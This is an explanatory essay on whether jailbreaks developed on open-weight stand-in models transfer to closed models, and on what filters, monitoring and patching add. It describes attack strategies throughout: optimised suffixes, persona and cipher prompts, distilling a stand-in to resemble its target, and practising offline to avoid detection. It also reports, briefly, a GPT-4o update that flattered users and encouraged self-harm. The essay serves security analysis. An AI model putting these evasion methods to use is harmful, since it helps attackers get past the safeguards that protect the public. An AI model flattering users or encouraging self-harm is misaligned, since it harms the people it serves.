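# What jailbreak transfer between language models means for the safeguards of closed models

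## Jailbreaks, stand-in models and the defences of a closed model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one fragment (a "token") at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Some of that writing deals with weapons, fraud or breaking into computers, so the model can often help with those too. Developers try to prevent this with safety training. After general training, they train the model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones, until it declines most harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway, for instance by presenting the request as role-play or translating it into a little-used language.

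A jailbreak that works on one model sometimes also works on another, which researchers call transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) explain that transfer worries companies that keep their models private because an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a model that anyone may download, then use it straight away on one that nobody outside the company can inspect. The downloadable model is the stand-in model (papers also call it a surrogate, source or substitute model), and the private one is the target model. They call transfer inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against models with heavy safety training.

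### Open weights and closed services

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that most of the leading models people call "open source" are actually open-weight, since their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training pipeline. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's service.

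A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once people have copied them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

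Having a model's weights makes it easier to prepare a jailbreak, partly because they make it possible to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of an input would raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. A person who can only type prompts and read replies (black-box access) mostly learns that an attempt failed. With access to the weights and internal values (white-box access), a program can work out which changes look promising, make them, and repeat the process thousands of times. These trials also go unobserved and require only computing time. Tse and colleagues note that once weights are out, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Failed attempts on a closed service, by contrast, pass through the developer's own computers, where it can look for them.

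An attacker who has an open-weight model needs it as a stand-in for a closed model only if they want something that the closed model alone can provide. Anyone content with what the open-weight model can do has no need of transfer, because a little further training ("fine-tuning") can remove its safety training altogether. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that somebody has fine-tuned for that purpose. They also cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so attackers do have something to gain from closed models, though the advantage of any one closed model does not last long.

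### What a closed service puts around its model

Safety training is built into the weights, and it is almost the only protection that an open-weight model keeps after release. The developer can supply filters with the model, but a user can switch them off. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) likewise write in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models rely on internal ones.

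The most familiar external defence is a filter, a second and usually smaller model that classifies text as acceptable or harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on the system that Anthropic later used to guard its Claude models, describes one filter that checks what the user sends and another that checks the answer while the model is still producing it. The input filter also has to catch attempts to evade the output filter. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filter that checks only the prompt misses more attacks, because an innocent-looking prompt can draw a harmful answer. A filter that waits for the answer catches more of them but uses more computation, because the large model has already done its work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer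 design that judges each answer together with the conversation around it. The design also adds small detectors that read the model's representations, the internal numerical values by which it encodes an input, which an outsider cannot see without the weights.

Other layers work more slowly. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Anthropic set up classifiers that review past traffic offline, a bounty for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and partnerships for sharing threat intelligence. The company also investigates patterns of violations and can act against the accounts behind them, and it can insert extra instructions mid-conversation when its classifiers flag possible misuse. Casper and colleagues also mention customer identity checks as an option. These measures can work even if the model does not resist the jailbreak, as long as somebody notices it.

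The developer of a closed model can also patch its safeguards after release. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a new classifier ready by the end of June that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In the meantime, Anthropic had suspended the model for all users to comply with a US export-control order. A developer can do neither with weights that people have already downloaded. The 99% figure covers only the technique that the classifier was built to catch, not related ones, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

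Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as several independent layers, so that if one fails the others still prevent harm. Independence matters for transfer because someone who prepares a jailbreak on a downloaded model is practising only against safety training, and that training is another company's. The target model may have been trained differently. Some developers, for example, add circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's representations when it begins to produce harmful content. The practice also didn't include the closed service's filters and monitors, so a prompt that transfers to the closed model can still fail because one of them catches it.

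### What carries over, and how far

People use "transfer" for three rather different things.

The simplest form of transfer is copying an exact prompt from one model to another. Cai and colleagues define transferability formally using a test *c* of whether an answer is harmful, such as a classifier or a human judge. A jailbreak prompt *p* is transferable from an original model to a new one if both models' answers to *p* are harmful according to *c*. Copying a prompt is a static attack, meaning that it is fixed in advance, and it may take only one query to the target.

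A jailbreak technique can work on the target model after some rewriting even when the original prompt fails. Angell and colleagues treat a jailbreak strategy as a rule that takes a harmful request and returns an altered version of it; their test set applies 33 strategies to 313 requests, which makes 10,329 inputs. Because a technique can be reworded, blocking one prompt may accomplish very little, and tests with copied prompts can understate what a patient attacker would achieve. But the rewriting requires trial and error on the target, and to that extent the attack becomes adaptive rather than transferred, meaning that it is adjusted to the particular defence it faces.

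The last is an attacking model, a language model that researchers train to write jailbreaks by rewarding it whenever an open-weight target complies. In this case, the attacker's skill is what transfers. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that this skill transfers unevenly between model families and depends heavily on which targets the attacker trained against. An attacking model that works over several turns can also adapt to the target's responses, so its success on a closed model reflects both what it learned on the stand-in and what it learns during the attack. It also generates more traffic, which gives monitors more to detect.

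A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most harmful requests in a domain, whereas a transferable one works across models. Anthropic uses "universal" in this sense when it describes attacks that extract detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions on a subject. A jailbreak can have either property without the other. One that gets answers to harmful questions across all of biology, but only from a single closed service, is universal and extremely serious. A prompt that gets the same one answer from ten companies' models is transferable but possibly trivial. Researchers have linked the two ideas at least since Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sought both properties in one attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, scores how many distinct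 offensive tasks a technique works on but has no separate score for how many models it works on.

### Measuring transfer

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made changes to images that a person would hardly notice but that caused a classifier to mislabel them. Other classifiers, trained separately, often mislabelled the same images. With one pair of simple classifiers for handwritten digits, images made to fool the first produced 87.1% errors on the second, while random noise of about the same strength produced 5%. Between two small neural networks, the figures were only 6.6% and 0%. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack a remote classifier at the company MetaMind.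 They trained a substitute on the labels it returned, altered images until the substitute mislabelled them, and found that MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then needed only 800 queries each to reach 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. These rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models, because a classifier fails when it picks any wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has to draw out a useful answer.

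Researchers still use the basic measure from that period, the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on the stand-in that also succeed on the target. If 600 of an attacker's 1,000 prompts work on an open-weight stand-in, and 90 of those 600 also work on the closed target, the transfer rate is 15%.

Transfer rate = 90 ÷ 600 = 15%

This figure alone does not show that the open-weight model helped. Perhaps 15% of all reasonably clever prompts succeed against the closed model, wherever they come from. Testing this requires comparable prompts prepared without the stand-in. Suppose those succeed 4% of the time.

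White-box leverage = 15% − 4% = 11 percentage points

White-box leverage is the extra success against a closed target that comes from full access to an open stand-in. If the comparison prompts in the example had also succeeded 15% of the time, the transfer rate would be the same but the leverage would be zero. Szegedy and colleagues used random noise as a similar check on how often the second classifier would have failed anyway.

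The 600 prompts that worked on the stand-in may lean towards milder requests that both models are inclined to answer. If so, the comparison prompts have to cover the same requests, or the leverage will look too large. The result also depends on the denominator. If none of the 400 discarded prompts would have worked on the target, the success rate across all 1,000 is 9% and the margin over the comparison prompts shrinks to 5 points. The early image studies hardly faced this problem, because Papernot and colleagues tuned their methods until nearly every altered image fooled the model they had made it for. With language models, prompts often fail on the stand-in, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses.

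The number of tries also matters. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Angell and colleagues therefore draw ten answers to every prompt, have another model score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request), and keep both the average and the highest score. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times averages only 0.1, but an attacker allowed ten tries gets the answer. The choice of judge can change the result just as much. Some studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is useless. An attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help, therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the replies and how many tries the attacker had.

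## Three views of what transfer implies

Researchers agree that some jailbreaks carry over from one model to another, but they draw different conclusions. Some argue that open weights expose closed models to attack. Others think a well-defended closed service stops most jailbreaks that attackers develop on other models. Still others think transfer matters less than it seems, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try a weaker one.

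Few of the people cited below set out to defend a position on transfer. Their claims come from papers, interviews and blog posts on related subjects, and some of those claims have changed since 2023. Each view therefore combines claims from several authors, who would not all accept every premise.

### Open weights expose closed models

1. Anyone can search for jailbreaks on an open-weight model for as long as they like, with full access and nobody watching.
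2. Language models share flaws, because they learn from similar text and come to represent it in similar ways.
3. Some jailbreaks found on an open-weight model will therefore work on closed models too.
4. Filters do not change this, because an attacker can design a jailbreak that gets past the filter as well.

Conclusion: keeping the weights secret does little to protect a closed model against jailbreaks.

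Most of this comes from a 2023 paper by Zou, Nicholas Carlini, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and others. They used a program to find text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. The same text also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though at very different rates. They thought it significant that the attack worked at all on Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, since both companies had probably built their models quite differently from the open-weight ones. They suggest that such behaviour may, to some extent, be "expected across language models trained on any similar sources".

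Angell and colleagues describe jailbreaks as "systematic exploits of shared representation spaces", meaning that a prompt works on two models when both encode it in much the same way. They think the common explanation, that safety training fails to generalise to forms of harmful request it did not cover, is incomplete. A gap in one company's training need not exist in another's. They connect shared representations with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the proposal that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on the same statistical picture of the world. If the hypothesis is right, a developer cannot escape the problem just by training in private, and the problem may get worse as models improve.

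They also find, as Zou and colleagues had only guessed, that an attacker can make a stand-in more like its target through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In their experiments this worked even when the stand-in was trained only on answers to harmless questions, which a closed service has no obvious reason to refuse. They conclude that stronger safety training cannot fix the weakness. All their models were open-weight, however, so applying the result to closed ones is an extrapolation.

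The fourth premise is the most contested. In 2023 the chat version of Claude appeared to screen some prompts before they reached the model, but Zou and colleagues expected this to help little. They wrote that years of attempts to build such detectors for image classifiers had "universally failed", because the attacker must then fool the detector and the model together, which they thought was as easy as fooling the model alone. Angell and colleagues disagree and recommend external filters. Someone who accepts their view can keep the first three premises but must accept the weaker conclusion that secrecy does little to protect the model, though the service around it may still be secure.

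Zou and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often against newer models than older ones, which they admitted is some evidence against the prediction that such attacks will keep beating safety training. They also noted that Vicuna, their main stand-in, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a distilled copy of one of the targets. The high success rates against OpenAI's models might therefore come from that similarity and be weak evidence about language models in general. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether success rates rose. A rise would help both sides of the argument, because it would suggest that unrelated models share less than the second premise needs, and also that an attacker can create the similarity by copying the target.

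Two members of that team, Kolter and Fredrikson, went on to found Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, the page for a September 2026 podcast, says that Fredrikson describes jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The quoted words are CyberScoop's summary of his remarks. The sentence puts the transfer in the past tense, then turns to a newer method, training attacking models by reinforcement learning. It does not indicate how often the older attacks would work today.

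Kolter raises a slightly different worry in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space interview from June 2026. He warns of "correlated failures" because "everyone is using a few models". A flaw in one popular model then affects all the products built on it at once, without any transfer between models. He was speaking mostly about prompt injection, where someone hides hostile instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Andy Zou makes a stronger claim about transfer in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, where he says that a prompt injection that works somewhere in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". He puts the transfer rate at 15 to 50%, depending on the model. Those attacks came from people attacking the agents directly, so they support the idea that models share flaws (premise 2) but don't show that open weights helped anyone find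 those flaws.

Kolter told Latent Space that a small filter can add a good deal of security with little loss of usefulness, although he doesn't expect complete protection, just as he doesn't expect software without bugs. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Gray Swan's products include a filter model. The view is also hard to reconcile with the fourth premise as his team put it in 2023.

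### A well-defended service breaks the link

People who put their trust in layered safeguards can grant that models share some flaws. They deny that this gets an attacker very far.

1. Jailbreaks prepared on one model work erratically on others, and worst on models with heavy safety training.
2. When an exact prompt becomes widely known, the developer of a closed model can patch its safeguards against it.
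3. A closed service has filters and monitors that an attacker cannot download and practise on.
4. An attacker who practises on the live service instead gives the developer a chance to notice.

Conclusion: an open stand-in is of little use against a well-defended closed service.

For the first premise, Angell and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 with negative results, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, and *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, by Schaeffer and colleagues. The second paper covers image attacks on models that take both images and text, so it cannot settle whether written prompts transfer. Calling transfer "erratic" is also a weaker claim than calling it "rare". An attacker with a thousand candidate prompts can tolerate a method that usually fails, provided that the target allows a thousand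 tries.

The case for patching comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on how well leading models' safeguards resist common jailbreaks. For their tests, the researchers mostly rewrote public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have already patched the exact versions. But they add a limit: "What transfers is the underlying mechanism, adapted to a fresh construction." Defence against a reworked prompt therefore depends on the filters and on whether anyone notices the attacker's trials.

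Developers' accounts of their own safeguards, such as Anthropic's, supply the other two premises, although Anthropic does not offer its safeguards specifically as an answer to transfer. Angell and colleagues propose the same remedy from the opposite starting point. They think the flaw lies in the representations themselves, so they want protection outside the model, where the developer can audit, tune and upgrade it separately. They also think an external filter has an easier task, because it only has to judge a text, while the model has to be both helpful and harmless as it writes.

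Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of robustness for a decade. According to the podcast host Nathan Labenz's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave was fairly pessimistic about safeguards until recently but now thinks developers can contain the risk of terrible misuse if they deploy models carefully. Labenz gives several reasons. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers monitor it, and there are better ways of monitoring a model's internal states. OpenAI and Anthropic have also done well in FAR.AI's tests.

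Timm, Gleave and colleagues recommend defence in depth, with filters on the input, the reasoning and the output. But these layers may not be fully independent. A filter is often a language model itself, and if it represents text much as the guarded model does, the same disguise might get past both. Zou and colleagues' earlier prediction about filters would then be partly right, even though the attacker never saw the filter.

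Attackers may also have a copy to practise on. The speakers in the Latent Space interview mention that Meta, OpenAI and Google have released filter models openly. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely a closed service's private filter resembles the published ones. Kolter adds that some other companies' guardrails already use Gray Swan's filter. A way past that filter could therefore work on several services.

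### The weakest capable model sets the risk

Both arguments so far concern a single pair of models, a stand-in and its target. FAR.AI looks at the whole market.

1. An attacker wants help with a task and does not care which model provides it.
2. Several models can provide it, and some of them have much weaker safeguards than others.
3. An attacker who gets a refusal from one model will try another.

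The weakest model that can do the task determines the risk, and whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another matters less.

FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states the premises in almost these words. An attacker who meets a refusal is "unlikely to give up and walk away", so the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". Timm and colleagues say that terrorists could "shop around". FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold. All four models were closed, so keeping weights private is not enough to make a model hard to jailbreak.

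FAR.AI does not itself draw the final conclusion, that transfer is secondary. That conclusion follows only if attackers can turn to a suitable weak model. Transfer also makes it easier to try several services, because attackers can reuse the same techniques on each. Timm and colleagues relied on this when they drew the attacks for every model from one pool of techniques, though some worked widely and others only on particular models or subjects.

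Writers who weigh open releases often reason similarly about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. For example, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published with the gpt-oss models in August 2025, describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other open-weight and closed models. The comparison covers what gpt-oss itself can do, but not its possible use as a stand-in for developing attacks on closed models. Zou and colleagues also used marginal reasoning to justify publishing their attack. They thought the added harm would be small for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely.

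People who accept the premises can still want opposite policies. FAR.AI wants to raise the minimum level of safeguards. It has published a standard built from defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, would relax the stronger safeguards. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him as seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue".

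The letter is milder and accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. It disputes the view that open models are dangerous and guarded closed models defend everyone else. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* recounts an incident in which users of a closed model unintentionally launched a serious cyberattack. Guardrails then kept other closed models from helping the defenders, who got help from an open-weight model instead.

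The existence of a weaker model isn't enough to support Sacks's conclusion, though. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker who goes from service to service may find a vulnerable model, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention to get caught. Each strong safeguard makes the last two outcomes more likely. This reason for keeping a strong safeguard weakens if the attacker can instead run an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody can detect the attempts.

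Bruce Schneier, a security expert, suspects that there are already many capable models. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller open models can equal frontier models if they have a better harness, the software that controls a model's inputs and outputs and can coordinate several models. If this is also true for dangerous tasks, attackers have little reason to use a closed model, though the lag of 6 to 12 months mentioned earlier suggests that they still have some.

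Developers could also widen the gap deliberately. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Gleave is enthusiastic about removing dangerous material from the training data of future models, so that powerful open models would be little cause for worry. If developers did this thoroughly, an open-weight model could give much less dangerous help, even if its safeguards were weak. People who wanted that help would have to go back to closed models, and transfer would matter more than it does now.

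### Where the views part

These positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest, and the remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. FAR.AI believes both that layered safeguards can work and that attackers will go around them. Angell and colleagues believe that models share a flaw, and they recommend an external filter.

1. Is the flaw shared? Angell and colleagues place it in representations that models have in common. If it lies in each company's safety training, jailbreaks should carry over mainly between models with similar training, or between a model and its imitations. Both explanations predict that closely related models will fall to the same prompts, so that finding alone cannot decide between them. Tests on unrelated models with heavy but different safety training would be more informative.

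2. How much transfer remains against current systems? The best-known success dates from 2023, and developers have since had years to train against attacks of that kind. The answer also depends on what the attacker carries over. A developer may be right that copied prompts now mostly fail, while Timm and colleagues are right that the technique behind them survives a rewrite.

3. Do defences generalise to attacks that their builders have not seen? Kolter says that models have become harder to jailbreak because developers trained them explicitly for it, and that size alone would not have done this. Such training might teach a model to recognise harmful requests in any disguise, or only in the disguises it practised on. In the second case a new technique developed on a stand-in could still get through, even if the model refused every jailbreak already in circulation. Zou and colleagues left open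 whether adversarial training would hold even against slightly modified versions of their own attack.

4. What do the outer layers add? In 2023 Zou and colleagues expected an attacker to beat a filter and a model together about as easily as the model alone. Gleave's change of mind rests largely on monitoring that hardly existed then. Much depends on whether filters fail on the same prompts as the models behind them, and on how many attempts an attacker can make on a live service before the developer reacts.

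5. Do closed models offer dangerous help that open-weight ones do not? If they don't, the other four questions lose most of their importance for public safety. If they do, the value of a transferred jailbreak depends on how large that advantage is and how long it lasts, which may differ between biology and hacking. Opinions on this are still moving. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, returned to his earlier position after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October, which he describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize".

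## What makes an open model a good stand-in for a closed one

In a February talk, Angell (2026) explained that practising on an open-weight stand-in lets an attacker use more kinds of attack than a closed service allows, without risking a ban. He knows jailbreak researchers who have received emails from frontier developers asking what they were trying to do. But practising this way helps only if the jailbreaks that work on the stand-in also work on the closed model, so which open-weight models make good stand-ins depends on why jailbreaks transfer.

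Almost any capable open-weight model can stand in for a closed one if jailbreaks exploit a flaw that all language models share. If they instead exploit accidental gaps left by one model's particular training, only that model's relatives and copies will work. The second case would be better for developers, because they have some control over how many of those relatives and copies are in circulation.

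*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) offers some support for a shared flaw. The researchers extracted a pattern in the model's representations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. The paper suggests that many jailbreaks may work through the same internal mechanism. Effective jailbreaks noticeably lowered the model's internal estimate of how harmful the prompt was. However, different jailbreaks could share a mechanism inside one model without different models sharing it.

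A jailbreak that works on a stand-in may succeed only because of quirks in that model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which a program searches for a sequence of text that breaks the stand-in. It reports that these sequences overfit, meaning that they depend on the stand-in's exact weights, so they transfer poorly. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy) also reports poor and inconsistent transfer of such sequences among 13 open models.

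### Similar models tend to fall to the same prompts

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the final version of their 2025 paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested whether similarity between models predicts jailbreak transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights. Each model answered each of 10,329 prompts (33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) ten times, and a judge model scored the resulting answers, about two million in total, from 0 to 1.

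Strength = the average of the ten scores

Success = the highest of the ten scores

An attacker would choose which prompts to keep by their strength on the stand-in, which is how reliably they defeat its safeguards. Success on the target shows whether the attacker would get at least one useful answer in ten tries.

For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so a study that draws a single answer can easily miss a jailbreak that works. Angell now thinks even ten is "nowhere near enough". His team later drew 10,000 answers to each harmful request, without any jailbreak, and some models gave harmful answers only once in several thousand tries. A target model that appears to resist a transferred prompt may just fail too rarely for a small test to catch.

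Angell and colleagues measured the similarity between models using harmless prompts rather than jailbreaks. They ran about 10,000 prompts through each model and recorded its representation of each prompt at one layer, somewhere past the middle of the network. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score measures how much two models' lists overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Two random lists of 100 drawn from 10,000 prompts would share about one prompt.

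This method compares which prompts each model places close together, rather than comparing the models' internal numbers directly, so it works for models that differ in size or even in how they split text into fragments.

Jailbreak transfer was higher between more similar models. The researchers compared 20 models, which make 380 ordered pairs of stand-in and target. They scored each pair by how well a prompt's strength on the stand-in predicted its success on the target, then averaged the two directions. The correlation between similarity and transfer was loose, but no highly similar pair had low transfer. A prompt that works nearly every time on the stand-in is also more likely to work on the target than one that works occasionally.

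Some of this may be because the models belong to the same family. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, since a developer often trains them on the same data or distils the small ones from the large ones. They may also have had much the same safety training. The similarity score cannot distinguish a shared way of representing language from shared gaps in that training.

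Angell found a tighter correlation among models with at least 14 billion weights and took this as consistent with the idea that models converge as they improve. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, ignoring the direction of transfer. Three of the six are successive versions of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama. With so few models, the tighter correlation could largely reflect the difference between closely related models and unrelated ones.

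Someone in the audience raised a sharper objection. A Llama model before it learns to refuse harmful requests and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way, yet behave completely differently when asked for something harmful. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity than harmful ones would be, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the example also shows that a good stand-in needs more than similar representations. A model without safeguards is useless for practising jailbreaks, however similar it is, because every prompt works on it.

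Persona-style jailbreaks, which disguise a request in ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers, which scramble its letters. Angell and colleagues argue that models represent natural language in similar ways, so an appeal that works on one has a good chance of working on another, whereas a cipher relies on a quirk of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often because some models cannot decode them. In his talk, Angell showed a model that misread a scrambled request and gave a useless answer. When a jailbreak fails for this reason, the target's safeguards may be no better than those of the model it worked on.

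He also doubts that a single mechanism lies behind every jailbreak. One theory is that models are vulnerable because they pack more concepts into their internal numbers than there is room for, so a well-chosen input can make one concept interfere with another. He thinks this fits optimised strings of text, which seem to work by suppressing the model's internal signal to refuse, but he is not sure it explains persona-style attacks.

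Whether a jailbreak exploits a flaw that models share or an accident of one model seems to depend on the kind of jailbreak. Persuasive language comes closer to exploiting a shared flaw, while ciphers and optimised strings depend more on the particular model. This complicates the argument that open weights expose closed models. Full access to a stand-in helps most with optimised strings, because a program needs gradients to search for them efficiently. A person or another language model can write persuasive prompts without that access. If these results hold for closed targets, the jailbreaks that transfer best are the ones for which an attacker least needs the weights, and having the weights would help the attacker less than the transfer rate suggests.

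### Moving the stand-in closer to its target

A correlation cannot show whether similarity causes transfer or whether both come from common ancestry, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. For three pairs of models, they used distillation to train the smaller model on the larger one's answers to harmless questions. They then used the smaller model as the stand-in and the larger one as the target.

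In the largest pair, with Google's Gemma 2 27B as the target and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B as the stand-in, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. These increases are large, given that pairs of the original models rarely scored above 0.5. Similarity rose mostly early in training, then levelled off. When the researchers distilled one Llama model into a smaller one, similarity hardly changed, perhaps because the two already had so much in common.

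Transfer rose in all three pairs, but by very different amounts. With the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, Angell described the gain as "a little bit marginal", though it grew with the size of the models. The researchers also used a program to optimise new attacks against each stand-in, before and after distillation. For these attacks, the gain was again marginal for the smallest pair, but for larger models it was "almost like a 50% increase" and then more. These figures are relative, so a 50% increase would raise a transfer rate of 10% to 15%.

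Distillation changed which of the fixed prompts counted as strong on the stand-in. After distillation, the prompts that beat the stand-in were more often ones that would also beat the target. It could not have made any prompt work better against the target, because neither the prompts nor the target changed. An attacker therefore gains no new jailbreaks, but can use the better stand-in to rule out more of the prompts that would fail. That means fewer failed attempts on the live service for the developer to notice.

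The optimised attacks come closer to showing that a better stand-in produces better jailbreaks, because the program wrote them against one particular version of the model. But the researchers counted only the attacks that were strong on the stand-in. Distillation may have changed how many attacks were strong enough to count, so the success rate over all attempts could look different.

An example from the talk shows how this sorting can work. A well-known role-play jailbreak worked on Qwen 2.5 7B almost every time, with an average strength near 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted it. After training on Llama's answers, Qwen resisted it far better, so the jailbreak would drop off the list of prompts that are strong on Qwen. Because it had never worked well on Llama, removing it would raise the transfer rate from Qwen to Llama, even though the only change was that Qwen had become safer.

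Angell thought this was the study's most interesting result but warned against drawing "wild conclusions" from one jailbreak. Qwen might have lost a weakness, picked up Llama's resistance, or changed merely because it had more training of any kind. The training also included some refusals of harmful requests, without which, he said, the model's safety training breaks down completely.

In an earlier draft of the abstract, the researchers wrote that greater similarity "causally" increases transfer, but they changed the word to "systematically" in the final version. The weaker word fits the evidence better because distillation copies many things at once, including style, knowledge and perhaps some refusal behavior, and the experiment does not separate the effect of similar representations from the effects of the rest.

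A more serious limit is that all 20 models, including those that served as the closed target, were open-weight. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and all of them took only text. None was protected by a filter or by monitoring for repeated attempts. An outsider could not compute the similarity score for a closed model, because that requires the internal values of both models. An attacker would have to guess which stand-in is closest from what is publicly known about how companies trained their models, whereas the closed model's developer could compute the score.

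The experiment also compares a good stand-in only with a less good one. To estimate white-box leverage, someone would have to compare an attacker who uses the distilled stand-in with one who spends the same effort on the target directly, or who works without a stand-in.

### Changes to inputs and changes to internal values

Anyone with a model's weights can attack it by directly changing its internal representations, the numbers it computes from an input, instead of searching for words that defeat its safeguards. Users of a closed service can't do this. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, first posted in October 2025, Gupta and colleagues asked whether such a change would also work in a second model. They concluded that changes to inputs can transfer, but changes to internal representations do not unless the two models' representations line up.

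They prove this for a deliberately simple case, two networks that always give the same output. The first network turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, written φ(*x*). It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, the output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network holds the same information in rotated form. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation (or a reflection) in *H* dimensions. The rotations cancel:

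(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, so a prompt that jailbreaks one must also jailbreak the other.

Now suppose that an attacker reaches into the first network and adds a small change δ to its internal numbers. The output shifts by w · δ. If the attacker can only make a change of length ε, the best choice is to point δ in the same direction as *w*, which shifts the output by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. When the attacker adds the same δ inside the second network, the output shifts by w · (Qδ) instead. The share of the effect that survives the move is

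R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is 1 if the rotation leaves *w* pointing the same way, 0 if it turns *w* through a right angle, and negative if the change now pushes the output the wrong way.

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/*H*. Each coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive, so R averages zero. Its typical size is about 1/√*H*, which is small when *H* is in the thousands.

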